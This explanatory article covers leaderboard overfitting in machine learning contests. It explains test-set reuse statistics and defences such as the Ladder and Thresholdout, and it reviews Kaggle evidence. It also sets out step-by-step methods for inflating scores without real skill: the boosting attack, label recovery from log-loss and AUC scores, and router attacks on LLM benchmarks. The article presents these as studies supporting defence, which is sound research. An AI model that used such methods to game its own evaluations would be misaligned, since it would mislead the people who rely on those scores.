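# Leaderboard overfitting and holdout reuse in machine learning competitions: the evidence, and what it means for safety contests

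## How a held-out test set works and how reuse can bias it

Leaderboard overfitting is a rise in competition scores that comes from fitting the particular examples in the scoring data, with no matching rise in performance on new examples. It can happen wherever people score many models, or many versions of one model, on the same hidden data. Competition hosts rank entrants this way, and researchers do the same to compare methods on benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with an agreed score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls predictive benchmarks the dominant methodology for evaluating machine learning models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) records an old complaint that researchers may overfit to benchmarks over time and build models that exploit artifacts of the data. Measurements of how often this happens are hard to interpret without some elementary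 statistics.

### Training, validation and test data

A developer usually starts with labelled examples, such as photographs with the name of the object in each, and divides them at random into three sets. The model learns from the training set. It can do well on those examples by memorising them, so its training score is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. The developer keeps the validation set out of training and uses it repeatedly to choose between models or adjust their settings. The developer keeps the test set, or holdout, out of both training and these choices, and uses it only for scoring.

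The test score is trustworthy because the model is independent of the test data, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. Strictly speaking, a developer who designs a second model after seeing the first one's test score loses that independence and no longer has a true test set, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out. For a series of benchmark contests, it recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each to a validation set after its round.

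The measured score is the share of the n test examples that a model labels correctly. The expected score is the probability that the model correctly labels a new example from the same distribution as the test set. The measured score is an estimate of the expected score, which nobody can observe directly.

### The contest format

In the usual form of machine learning competition, which Blum and Hardt (2015) describe in *The Ladder*, the host publishes a labelled training set and the test examples but withholds the test labels. An entry is a list of predicted labels, one for each test example. Hundreds of teams may take part, each may submit many times, and a running score shows how they compare.

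Kaggle, the most widely used platform for such contests, divides the test set into a public and a private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, describes the procedure. Entrants submit predictions for the whole test set and should not know which part each example belongs to, because Kaggle shuffles the two together. The server scores every entry on both parts but shows only the public score. When the contest closes, Kaggle releases the private scores, which determine the winner.

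Kaggle usually draws the split at random but splits by date in time-series contests, according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*. Splitting by date means the two parts may differ because conditions changed over time, and not only by chance as in a random split. Before the deadline, each competitor can pick a few submissions, usually two, for the final evaluation, as Packt notes.

Other hosts use variations of this pattern. Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes a public score based on a stated percentage of the test data and a final ranking based on the rest. A staff reply in DrivenData's *Is the leaderboard test set the final test set?* says that the final score instead covers the entire test set, including the public part, which is generally a third to a half of the whole. A large share of that final score therefore comes from examples on which entrants have already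 had feedback.

A separate, private part of the test set protects the final ranking from this feedback, but the public leaderboard remains exposed. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the typical failure, in which a team's public score keeps improving while its model's true performance does not. Blum and Hardt report that Kaggle's main defence was to limit how often teams could resubmit and, to some extent, how many digits of the score they saw.

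### Why a score falls on a new test set

Suppose someone collects a second test set and a model scores lower on it. Overfitting is one explanation among several. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the change into three parts. They work with error rates; in terms of accuracy the same identity is:

old measured score − new measured score
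= (old measured − old expected)
+ (old expected − new expected)
+ (new expected − new measured)

The difference between the old measured and old expected scores is the adaptivity gap. The difference between the two expected scores is the distribution gap, which appears when the new examples are systematically harder or easier for the model. The remaining difference, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap, is sampling error on the new test set. The three gaps add up exactly to the difference between the two measured scores because the expected scores cancel. Even a model whose developer had never seen the old test set would show some adaptivity gap by chance, in either direction. Adaptation to the test set pushes that gap upwards.

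For example, ResNet-152, an image classifier, scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet data and 67.0% on the new set, a fall of 11.3 percentage points. Suppose its expected scores were 77.8% on the old distribution and 67.5% on the new one. The fall would then consist of an adaptivity gap of 0.5 points, a distribution gap of 10.3 and a sampling error of 0.5. The same two measurements would also fit an expected score of 70.0% on the old distribution, which would make the adaptivity gap 8.3 points and the distribution gap 2.5.

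Recht and colleagues could rule out chance as the main cause of the difference in scores because their new test set had 10,000 images. They saw no clear way to separate the adaptation gap from the distribution gap for a single model, so they compared many models. A Kaggle contest with a random split is easier to interpret because its public and private parts share one distribution. The difference between public and private scores therefore reflects only adaptation and chance.

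### How much chance alone can do

Suppose one model is fixed before anyone looks at the test data. If its expected accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n test items has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) due to chance, and about 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard deviations of p. Near 50% accuracy, this range is roughly ±10 percentage points for 100 test items, ±3 points for 1,000 and ±1 point for 10,000.

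A leaderboard has many models on it, and the host would like all the scores to be right together. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, puts the probability that one model's measured score is off by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k models, the probability that at least one score is off by that much is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities, or 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Statisticians call this step the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

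ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

For 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, there is a 95% probability that every measured score on a 10,000-item test set lies within about 2.3 points of its expected score. On a 100-item test set, the margin is about 23 points. The number of test items affects the margin far more than the number of models, which enters only through its logarithm. With a million models instead of 1,000, the margin at 10,000 items rises from 2.3 points to 3.0.

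These bounds limit how wrong any score can be, but the winner's score is still biased upward. If 50 entrants guess independently and at random on 100 two-way questions, each has a true accuracy of 50%, and each score has a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best entrant should score around 61%, about 11 points above its true accuracy. Its expected score on a fresh set of 100 questions is 50%.

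| Test items | 95% interval, one model near 50% | Bound for 1,000 models fixed in advance | Expected excess of the best of 50 equal entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 23 points | 11 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 7.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 2.3 points | 1.1 points |

The inflation in this example comes entirely from reporting the highest of many noisy scores. Nobody cheated or saw a score before submitting. Dwork and colleagues list this misuse under the names multiple comparisons, p-hacking and data dredging. It affects private leaderboards too. Each private score may be an unbiased estimate for its own entry, but the top score is too high on average because it was selected for being the highest. Real entrants often build similar models whose errors on the test set overlap, so the excess is smaller than it is for independent guessers.

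### When entries depend on earlier scores

The bound for k models covers all k scores at once, so it still holds for a winner picked afterwards. For 50 models and 100 items, it is about 20 points, more than the 11 points of expected excess. The bound requires the list of models to be independent of the test data. A team breaks that condition as soon as it changes its model in response to its public leaderboard score.

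A team's first score on a 100-item public test set can take 101 values, from none correct to all correct. If the team uses each score to choose its next entry, it could make up to 101 different second entries and 101², or 10,201, different third entries. The host receives only three entries, but which three depends partly on chance features of the test sample. To remain valid, a union bound has to cover every entry the team could have made. Gelman and Loken called this branching the "garden of forking paths", a phrase that Dwork and colleagues adopt.

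The number of possible entries grows by a factor of n + 1 at each step, so its logarithm grows in proportion to k. With 1,000 entries and 10,000 items, a union bound over all the possibilities is about 68 points, which is too loose to be useful.

Scores can still be accurate when the guarantee is useless, so showing that they can go wrong requires an actual strategy. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) pointed to one from privacy research. An analyst chooses many functions in advance and asks for their exact averages on a hidden dataset. A number of functions proportional to the size of the dataset is enough for the analyst to reconstruct nearly all of the data from the answers. The analyst can then easily construct one more function, the only one chosen adaptively, whose average on the dataset is far from its true expectation.

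In this literature, a query is a request for an average, and a leaderboard score is the answer to one. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, compare how many test items a host needs to answer k queries to within an error α. Ignoring constants, the host needs about log(k)/α² items if the queries are fixed in advance, and about k/α² if it returns exact averages to an analyst who adapts queries to earlier answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, express the same contrast as an error on n test items, which is √(log(k)/n) for fixed queries and √(k/n) for adaptive ones. For 1,000 queries and 10,000 items, the errors are 2.6 and 32 percentage points, again ignoring constants.

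The host can strengthen the guarantee by adding random noise to every answer. The noise hides the contribution of any single test example, so the analyst learns about the distribution but little about the particular sample. Dwork and colleagues proved this using differential privacy, which requires that changing one record barely alter the probability of any output. With noise, the number of test items needed for k adaptive queries grows with √k, and Bassily and colleagues reduced the requirement to about √k/α², where α is the error tolerance. A hundredfold increase in queries therefore requires ten times the data with noisy answers and a hundred times the data with exact ones. The square-root rate often quoted as the worst case for adaptive reuse applies to a host who adds noise in this way, while a leaderboard that reports exact scores has the weaker, linear guarantee.

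Two further results from Dwork and colleagues qualify this. The first is an algorithm whose data requirement grows only with a power of log k, nearly as slowly as for fixed queries, but whose running time is exponential in the dimension of the data. The second, a practical method for analysts who adapt only occasionally, requires about r·log(k)/α² data points, where r is the number of rounds in which new queries depend on old answers. A thousand entries submitted in five batches therefore carry much less risk of overfitting than a thousand submitted one after another.

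Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, showed that no computationally efficient method can in general answer more than about n³ adaptive queries accurately from n samples. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n², which matches what adding noise achieves. With any such method, the test set therefore has to grow at least as fast as √k to answer k adaptive queries accurately.

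Both proofs use an analyst who knows the distribution but not the sample. The analyst identifies which examples the host holds by adapting a technique for tracing pirated films to the customers who leaked them. Once it has identified nearly all of them, it asks a question on which the sample misrepresents the distribution. The results assume that the data have many dimensions relative to the sample size n, and that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second assumption is standard in cryptography. If the dimension grows as fast as n², even unlimited computing power does not help the host.

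Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a leaderboard rule that releases a new score only when an entry clearly beats the best so far. It avoids these limits by guaranteeing only that the best score is accurate, and it gives no estimate for the other entries.

An entrant in an ordinary contest does not know the distribution and is usually trying to build a better model, so the worst case may be a poor guide to what happens in practice. Experts were nevertheless pessimistic in 2014. Hardt and Ullman named data science competitions as an extreme example of adaptive analysis, and Dwork and colleagues wrote that comparing Kaggle scores on reused and fresh test data frequently revealed significant overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues later examined 120 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of such overfitting.

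## Raising a leaderboard score without learning: the 2015 attack and the Ladder

An entrant can climb a public leaderboard without training a model or looking at the data. Blum and Hardt published a method for doing this in 2015, which they call the boosting attack, and proposed the Ladder as a defence. The attack reaches the √(k/n) error that worst-case analysis allows for k adaptive queries on n test items.

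### The boosting attack

Suppose the public leaderboard uses n hidden yes-or-no labels and the host reports the accuracy of every entry. The attacker takes three steps:

1. Submit k lists of random answers and note the accuracy of each.
2. Reverse every answer in the lists that score below half, and leave the other lists alone.
3. For each example, take the majority vote of the k lists, and submit the result.

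Reversing a list with 46% accuracy produces one with 54%, so after step 2 no list does worse than chance on the public labels. The accuracy of a random list has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 5 points for 100 labels. A normally distributed quantity lies √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean on average. The adjusted lists therefore have an average public accuracy of

1/2 + 1/√(2πn),

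or 54% for 100 labels. This is also the probability that any one list is right about any one public label. The lists are independent of each other, so the number of correct votes for a label is roughly normal, with a mean of k/2 + k/√(2πn) and a standard deviation close to √k/2. The majority is right when that number exceeds k/2. Since the mean lies √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations above k/2, the expected public accuracy is about

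Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

With 100 submissions and 100 labels, a typical label gets 54 correct votes, give or take 5, and the majority vote scores about 79%. The best of the 100 random lists would score only about 62%. With 10,000 labels, the majority vote scores about 53%. The vote's accuracy on new examples is 50% in every case.

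| Public labels | 100 submissions | 1,000 submissions | 100 submissions, low scorers discarded | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 99% | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 79% | 57% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 60% | 52% | 50% |

The attack in Blum and Hardt's paper is slightly weaker than this one. It discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them, so only about k/2 lists vote and the expected accuracy is about Φ(√(k/(πn))). Feldman and colleagues found that attacks of this kind gain less when there are many classes.

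Only the last entry depends on earlier scores. The attacker can write all the random lists in advance and send them in one batch, so capping the number of rounds gives no protection while the host reports exact scores. Blum and Hardt note that Dwork and colleagues' guarantee for analysts who adapt only occasionally relies on splitting the sample.

Rounding the scores does not help much either. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still works when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is too fine to stop the attack on test sets of up to ten billion labels. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the public leaderboard used 4,000 of the 12,000 labels, and the attacker did not know which ones. The final vote still beat chance on those 4,000, but its accuracy stayed near 50% on the other 8,000.

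Hardt also tried the idea on a model of the Heritage Health Prize, a contest Kaggle hosted from 2011 to 2013 in which entrants predicted how long patients would spend in hospital. His notebook, *The Leaderboard Problem*, replaces random answers with random mixtures of two existing solutions, keeps the mixtures that beat the average of the two, and combines them by majority vote. In the simulation, about 700 submissions moved an entrant from about 150th to sixth place on the public leaderboard.

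This result is only indicative. Hardt did not have the hidden values, so he generated artificial ones to match two benchmark scores that Kaggle had published. His two starting solutions were noisy copies of those artificial values, so the simulated attacker began with fairly good entries. The notebook also mistakenly treats one published score as a mean of squares, although its scoring function takes the square root of that mean. As a result, the artificial values are more spread out than the published scores imply.

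### Recovering labels from the score

An accuracy score shows only how many answers were right. Contests that ask for probabilities often use log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the entrant gave to the correct class, averaged over the test examples. Its value can reveal which answers were right.

Suppose there are two examples, A and B, each with three possible classes. The entrant gives A's classes the probabilities e⁻², e⁻¹ and the remainder, so A contributes a loss of 2, 1 or about 0.7. The entrant gives B's classes the probabilities e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder, so B contributes 8, 4 or about 0.02. If the host reports an average loss of 3, the two losses add up to 6. Only 2 + 4 gives that total, so the entrant knows that A belongs to the first class and B to the second.

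This illustration comes from *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017). Whitehill carried out the attack in a Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening. The first stage had 512 test images in three classes, and Kaggle reported the log loss on all of them up to five times a day. Whitehill worked mostly in batches of six images. He gave the labels he already knew a probability near 1, which adds almost nothing to the loss. For images he had not yet reached, he gave each class equal probability, which adds a known constant. He could then work out the loss on the current six images, and a program compared it with the loss for each of the 3⁶, or 729, possible sets of labels.

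After 98 rounds, Whitehill had all 512 labels, a log loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 contestants, without having trained a classifier. The final ranking used a larger test set, of which those 512 images made up a quarter, and he fell to 225th. He concludes that hosts should judge contestants only on examples that never contributed to a reported score. DrivenData goes against that advice by including the public part of the test set in the final score.

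Scoring only part of the test set does not prevent this attack. Whitehill showed in simulation that a variant works even if the attacker doesn't know which examples are scored, as long as they stay the same. Numerical precision limits the attack in practice. Kaggle-style rules keep submitted probabilities away from 0 and 1, so different labelings can produce nearly the same loss, and Whitehill never found suitable probabilities for batches of seven examples.

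AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, reveals less about the labels but can sometimes determine them all. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives an example with four cases to which an entrant assigns the probabilities 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. If the reported AUC is 0.75, the cases at 0.5 and 0.9 must be positive and the others negative. An AUC of 1 would leave three possible labelings.

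On larger test sets, an entrant can still deduce some labels if the AUC is close to 1 and the number of positives is known. With 45 negative and 55 positive cases, an entrant who scores an AUC of 0.985 can deduce that the 7 lowest-ranked cases are negative and the 17 highest-ranked are positive. Finding the remaining labels by brute force soon becomes impossible as the test set grows, because Whitehill proved that the number of labelings consistent with any AUC strictly between 0 and 1 grows exponentially with the number of cases. His simulation of the brute-force approach used 16 cases and gained only a little accuracy.

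Hosts could prevent all of this by reporting no scores, but as *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) points out, scores also help contestants concentrate on the more promising methods.

### How the Ladder works

The Ladder keeps the leaderboard but restricts what the host reports. The host picks a step size η and, for each new entry, does the following:

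1. Compute the entry's error rate on the hidden labels, without publishing it.
2. If that error rate is lower than the best published one by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. It becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best published error rate is 20%. An entrant whose model has an error rate of 19.4% sees 20% again and learns only that the model did not beat it by a full point. A model with an error rate of 18.7% gets a published score of 19%.

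The proof again counts the entries that a team could make, which are far fewer under the Ladder than with exact scores because most replies repeat the previous one. An error rate that starts at 100% or less can fall by η only about 1/η times, so the rounds in which the score improved and the scores published in those rounds are enough to reconstruct every reply. That leaves at most about (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) possible entries. The logarithm of this number grows with log k, so a union bound over all the entries gives a usable result.

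A small step gives precise scores but allows many improvements, and a large step does the reverse. With the best compromise, Blum and Hardt show that the published best score differs from the true best by at most about

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

ignoring constants. They also prove that no leaderboard rule can do better than about √(log(k)/n), even when entrants fix all their models in advance.

Putting 1,000 entries, 10,000 labels and a 5% failure probability into the Ladder theorem gives an error bound of about 16 points. The union bound was 68 points for exact scores and 2.3 for models fixed in advance. With a million entries, the Ladder's bound rises only to about 19 points. A host would still want a much smaller error, so the theorem is more useful for showing how slowly the risk grows with the number of entries than for certifying a particular score. With 100 labels and 1,000 entries, the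 bound is about 80 points, which is too large to be useful.

#### The parameter-free version

A step η that suits the first week of a contest may be too large at the end, so Blum and Hardt give a version that sets the step from the data. The host compares the new entry with the best so far, example by example, and computes the standard deviation s of the differences in loss. The new entry's average loss must be lower by more than s/√n, about one standard error. Two similar models make mostly the same mistakes, so s is small and the host can recognise a small improvement.

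This amounts to a one-sided paired t-test at a significance level of about 0.15. Blum and Hardt call their use of the test primarily heuristic. The entries depend on earlier scores, which breaks the test's assumptions, and the host applies the test many times without correcting for the repetition. The theorem covers the version with a fixed step.

They tested the parameter-free version against a boosting attack adapted to it, which combines only the entries that lowered the published error. The published score stayed within the range that chance would produce among k random entries. Each new record is harder to beat than the last, so k random entries set only about log k records, which leaves the attacker few entries to combine.

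To test the Ladder on ordinary entrants, Blum and Hardt used it to recompute both leaderboards of Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest from 1,785 submissions. The contest had 200 teams, 3,600 public examples and 8,400 private ones. Among the top ten, the sixth and eighth places swapped on the private leaderboard, and three neighbouring entries changed order on the public one. None of these changes was statistically significant. Kaggle's own leaderboard had shown little overfitting for the Ladder to correct in this contest, but the experiment shows that the Ladder would have done the ranking little harm.

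#### What the Ladder leaves out

The Ladder gives no new estimate for entries that set no record, which makes it harder to learn what works. Its guarantee depends on how the host extends the rule from one best score to a full ranking. The host can simply run a separate Ladder for each team, but a team can defeat that by opening several accounts. The host can instead run one Ladder for each place in the ranking, which Blum and Hardt describe as more conservative.

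### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed another fix in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, gives an analyst unlimited use of the training data but only indirect access to the holdout. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a model's accuracy. Thresholdout computes it on both the training set and the holdout, then checks whether the two values differ by more than a threshold, adding random noise to the comparison.

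If the values are close, the analyst gets the training value, which was already available. If they are far apart, the analyst has probably overfitted the training set, and the gatekeeper returns the holdout value with noise added. Each noisy answer uses part of a fixed budget, and the gatekeeper stops answering when the budget runs out. Analysts can therefore ask many questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows at most with the square of the holdout's size.

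The reusable holdout suits a research group better than a typical contest, because it requires the host to evaluate each entry on the training set as well as the holdout. A contest entry is often just a list of answers for the test examples, which is enough for the Ladder but gives the host nothing to evaluate on the training set.

### Breaking the Ladder on small samples

Under the Ladder, an attacker can still see which entry set the latest record. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) designed an attack that uses this information. They ran biomedical contests, where patient data are scarce and the hidden set may contain a few dozen or a few hundred people.

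Their contests ask for a number, such as a cognitive test score, which entrants predict from many measured features. In a simple attack, an entrant fits one model to each feature, submits them all, and builds a larger model from the features whose models scored best. This works well when the leaderboard reports exact scores. The Ladder resists it because most of the single-feature models produce no new score, so the attacker cannot tell which of them did well.

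The stronger attack adds one feature at a time. The attacker submits every single-feature model, finds the one responsible for the last improvement, and keeps that feature. The attacker then submits every pair that includes it, then every triple that includes the best pair, and so on. Each round adds a feature that happens to fit the hidden data.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 1,000 features, none of them related to the outcome, and about 40 people in the public test set. After ten rounds the Ladder published a mean squared error of about 0.4, while the expected error on fresh data was about 1, no better than predicting the average for everyone. They also found overfitting in brain-scan data from 628 people after shuffling the outcomes. It grew with each round and was worse when the host accepted weaker evidence of an improvement.

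This does not contradict the theorem. The parameter-free rule has no proven guarantee, squared error has no upper limit, and with 40 examples even the fixed-step guarantee is too loose to be informative. The attack also needs almost 10,000 submissions for ten rounds with 1,000 features, and it assumes that the host does not limit submissions.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed LadderBoot, which adds random variation to the published score. The host draws new samples from the hidden examples with replacement, computes the score on each, and publishes the average. This average varies from one submission to the next even when the best model has not changed, so the attacker has trouble telling which submissions set a new best score. In the simulation, averaging over 10 samples hid these improvements, but averaging over 100 or 1,000 did not.

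An attacker can defeat LadderBoot by submitting the same entry many times and averaging the replies. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest rejecting identical entries, but still want a limit on submissions. How high that limit can safely be is an open question in their setting. They also expect most participants to behave far better than their attackers.

### Developers who behave like the Ladder

Blum and Hardt end by suggesting that researchers who see exact scores in effect apply the Ladder's rule themselves if they use the scores only to check whether their latest model is clearly better than the previous best. They then ignore the small fluctuations that an attacker would exploit. This could explain why reuse sometimes does little damage even without a protected leaderboard.

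The idea is plausible for a contest with a single score, because a team that drops a change when it doesn't clearly improve the score learns little about the test set. But Blum and Hardt offered no records of how researchers use their scores, and a team that keeps every change that adds a hundredth of a point is not following the Ladder. The explanation also assumes that everyone agrees on which model is best.

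*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines what happens without that agreement. Language models are usually scored separately on several tasks, and users may care about some tasks more than others. A model that sets no record on the overall average can still be the best for someone who cares mainly about mathematics.

Suppose three models are submitted in order, with error rates on two tasks of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). With equal weights, the second model lowers the best average error from 0.5 to 0.4. The third model's average is worse, at 0.5, but its error on the second task is 0.1, far below the previous best of 0.4. Each model sets a record under some weighting, so a host who wants accurate rankings for every user has to release information about all three.

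Allouah and Duchi measure this with what they call frontier capacity, the length of the longest sequence of models in which each beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some permitted weighting of the criteria. With a single score and a margin γ, the capacity is at most about 1/γ + 1, and the Ladder's analysis relies on the same counting argument. If users may combine the criteria in any proportions, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

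A large capacity undoes the Ladder's protection. The proof takes a long sequence of such record-setting score profiles and encodes one adaptive query in each as a small change to the scores. The change is too small to stop the model from setting its record, so the host must publish a score that contains the answer. An analyst who asks only for the best model so far can therefore extract an answer to an arbitrary query in every round. Publishing only the winner's name does not prevent this, because the analyst can find each hidden value by binary search, comparing it with a series of known ones.

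For a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the test set still needs to grow only in proportion to log k. Once the number of criteria reaches some unknown multiple of log k, the test set must grow in proportion to √k, as it must for general adaptive queries. In a simulation with 4,096 submissions, Allouah and Duchi needed 36 criteria, three times the base-2 logarithm of 4,096, before every submission could set a record under its own weighting.

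The result depends heavily on which comparisons users make. If they look at one criterion at a time and never combine them, frontier capacity grows only in proportion to the number of criteria. The √k penalty then reappears only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. A benchmark with ten columns and no custom weightings is therefore much closer to the ordinary Ladder than the exponential result suggests.

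### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four benchmarks: HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. They divided the questions into a reused part, which supplied the feedback, and a held-out part. They used a small separate portion only to select two strong models with different weaknesses. Each submission was a router, a rule that assigns each question to one of the two models, in this case at random. At the end, the attacker combined the successful routers by majority vote, much as in the boosting attack.

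They compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the attacker saw a result only when a router set a new record on the overall average. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission had scored at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

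| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | False winners, Pareto | False winners, single score | Random routers revealed, Pareto | Random routers revealed, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% | 1,018 | 2.2 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% | 529 | 2.3 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 12,964 | 0.01 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% | 1,787 | 1.8 |

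The average false-winner rate was 95% with Pareto feedback and 49% with a single score. No final router came first on the held-out questions in any of the 250 trials per benchmark. The rates differ because Pareto feedback revealed hundreds or thousands of routers whose lucky answers the attacker could combine, while a single score usually revealed about two (see the last two columns, which give averages per trial).

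A rate of 49% is still high for a leaderboard that publishes only records. The attacker submitted 2,048 entries to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others, and started with models that already ranked near the top, so a little luck could be enough to win first place. This single-score leaderboard also lacked the Ladder's margin. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell from 56% to 8.4% with a single score, but only from 93% to 67% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced the false-winner rate further but hid some genuine improvements.

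They also designed a Frontier Ladder, which keeps a new model's scores only if they clearly improve on the best result under some permitted weighting of the criteria, and adds noise to the scores it publishes. It builds on Hardt's Shaky Ladder of 2017, a noisy single-score version whose error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/5) instead of n^(−1/3). The Frontier Ladder needs a test set close to the theoretical minimum size, but that minimum is large when there are many criteria and users can weight them freely.

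Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this weakness affects ordinary development. Their attacker submitted thousands of random routers, which no laboratory would do to build a better model. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh samples. Until someone does that, good results from single-score contests are weak evidence that a benchmark with many task scores can withstand as much reuse.

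## Kaggle: public and private scores in 120 competitions

The attacks show that leaderboard scores can be badly misleading, but most Kaggle entrants are trying to build good models. Roelofs and colleagues used Kaggle's records to measure how much reuse had inflated those entrants' public scores, and in most contests they found very little inflation. They treated 19 of the 120 contests as outliers, mostly because the test sets were small or badly split. These outliers are the contests that most resemble a small specialist competition.

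### The data, and why the private score can stand in for fresh data

Kaggle publishes a dataset called Meta Kaggle, which records its competitions, their submissions and the scores. At the time of the study, Kaggle listed 1,461 active and completed competitions. Roelofs and colleagues kept the 120 classification contests that had at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and used a scoring metric that appeared in at least ten contests. Of these, 34 used accuracy, 40 AUC, 17 MAP@K, 15 log loss and 14 a multiclass version of log loss. MAP@K scores ranked lists of up to K suggestions, such as adverts that a user might click, and gives more credit when the right ones are near the top.

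Entrants cannot use the private scores to choose their models, so under a random split a submission's private accuracy on average equals its expected accuracy on new examples. Public accuracy minus private accuracy is therefore the adaptivity gap plus the sampling error on the private items.

### All submissions, then the best tenth

Roelofs and colleagues began with the contests scored on accuracy and plotted each submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. Without overfitting, the points should lie near the diagonal, where the two are equal. If overfitting were widespread, later submissions would gain public accuracy but not private accuracy. A straight line fitted to the points ran close to the diagonal in 33 of the 34 contests, and the exception was a robotics contest with a faulty split.

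They looked most closely at the four accuracy contests with the most submissions.

| Contest | Submissions | Public items | Private items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we predict voting outcomes? | 35,247 | 249,344 or 696 | 249,343 or 696 |
| Allstate Purchase Prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 |
| TensorFlow Speech Recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 |
| Cdiscount Image Classification | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 |

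The paper gives two sizes for the voting contest, the larger in its main text and the smaller, 696, in its appendix. If the smaller figure is right, entrants made about 50 submissions for every public item without producing a large gap between public and private scores, which would suggest that even small test sets can withstand many submissions. That conclusion isn't reliable while the two figures conflict.

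With the boosting attack, one attacker who controlled 24,532 submissions to a contest with 59,657 public yes-or-no labels would have reached about 70% public accuracy, while private accuracy stayed at 50%. Nothing like this happened in the Allstate contest, although its entrants had the same number of submissions between them.

An average over all submissions could hide overfitting among the leaders, who have usually had the most feedback and whose scores matter most. Roelofs and colleagues therefore repeated the plots for the 10% of submissions with the highest public accuracy. In the voting and Cdiscount contests, the fitted line still followed the diagonal. In the other two, it was off by about one percentage point. The leading Allstate entries did better on the public items than on the private ones, while the leading speech-recognition entries did worse.

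We would expect some gap in this group even without adaptation, because a high public score is partly luck. But luck is a poor explanation for the gap in Allstate. With accuracies around 55% and test sets of that size, the difference between public and private accuracy has a standard deviation of only about 0.24 points. Either the entrants adapted slightly to the public items, or the public and private items differed slightly in some other way. In the speech contest, which had 3,171 public items, a one-point shift is between one and two standard deviations and could easily be chance.

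### The re-splitting test

For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated a p-value, the probability that a random split of the test set would produce a gap between public and private accuracy at least as large as the one observed. The calculation holds fixed the submission's total number of mistakes and the sizes of the two parts.

Take a contest with 300 public and 700 private items, and a submission that gets 80% of all 1,000 right. It makes 200 mistakes. A random split puts 60 of them in the public part on average, with a standard deviation of

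√(300 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 700/999) ≈ 5.8.

The accuracies differ by 5 points or more only if the public part contains at most 49 mistakes or at least 71. The probability of that is about 0.07, so a 5-point gap would be unremarkable in this contest. With ten times as many items in each part, the probability of the same gap would be about one in 100 million.

If chance were the only cause of the gaps, 5% of submissions would have a p-value below 0.05, 10% below 0.1, and so on. The voting contest came close to this pattern, as did each team's first submission in the speech and Cdiscount contests. Most of the other groups had far more small p-values than chance would produce. The p-values were smallest for the top 10% of submissions, larger for all submissions together, and largest for first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, since a team's first entry is the least adapted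 to the test set.

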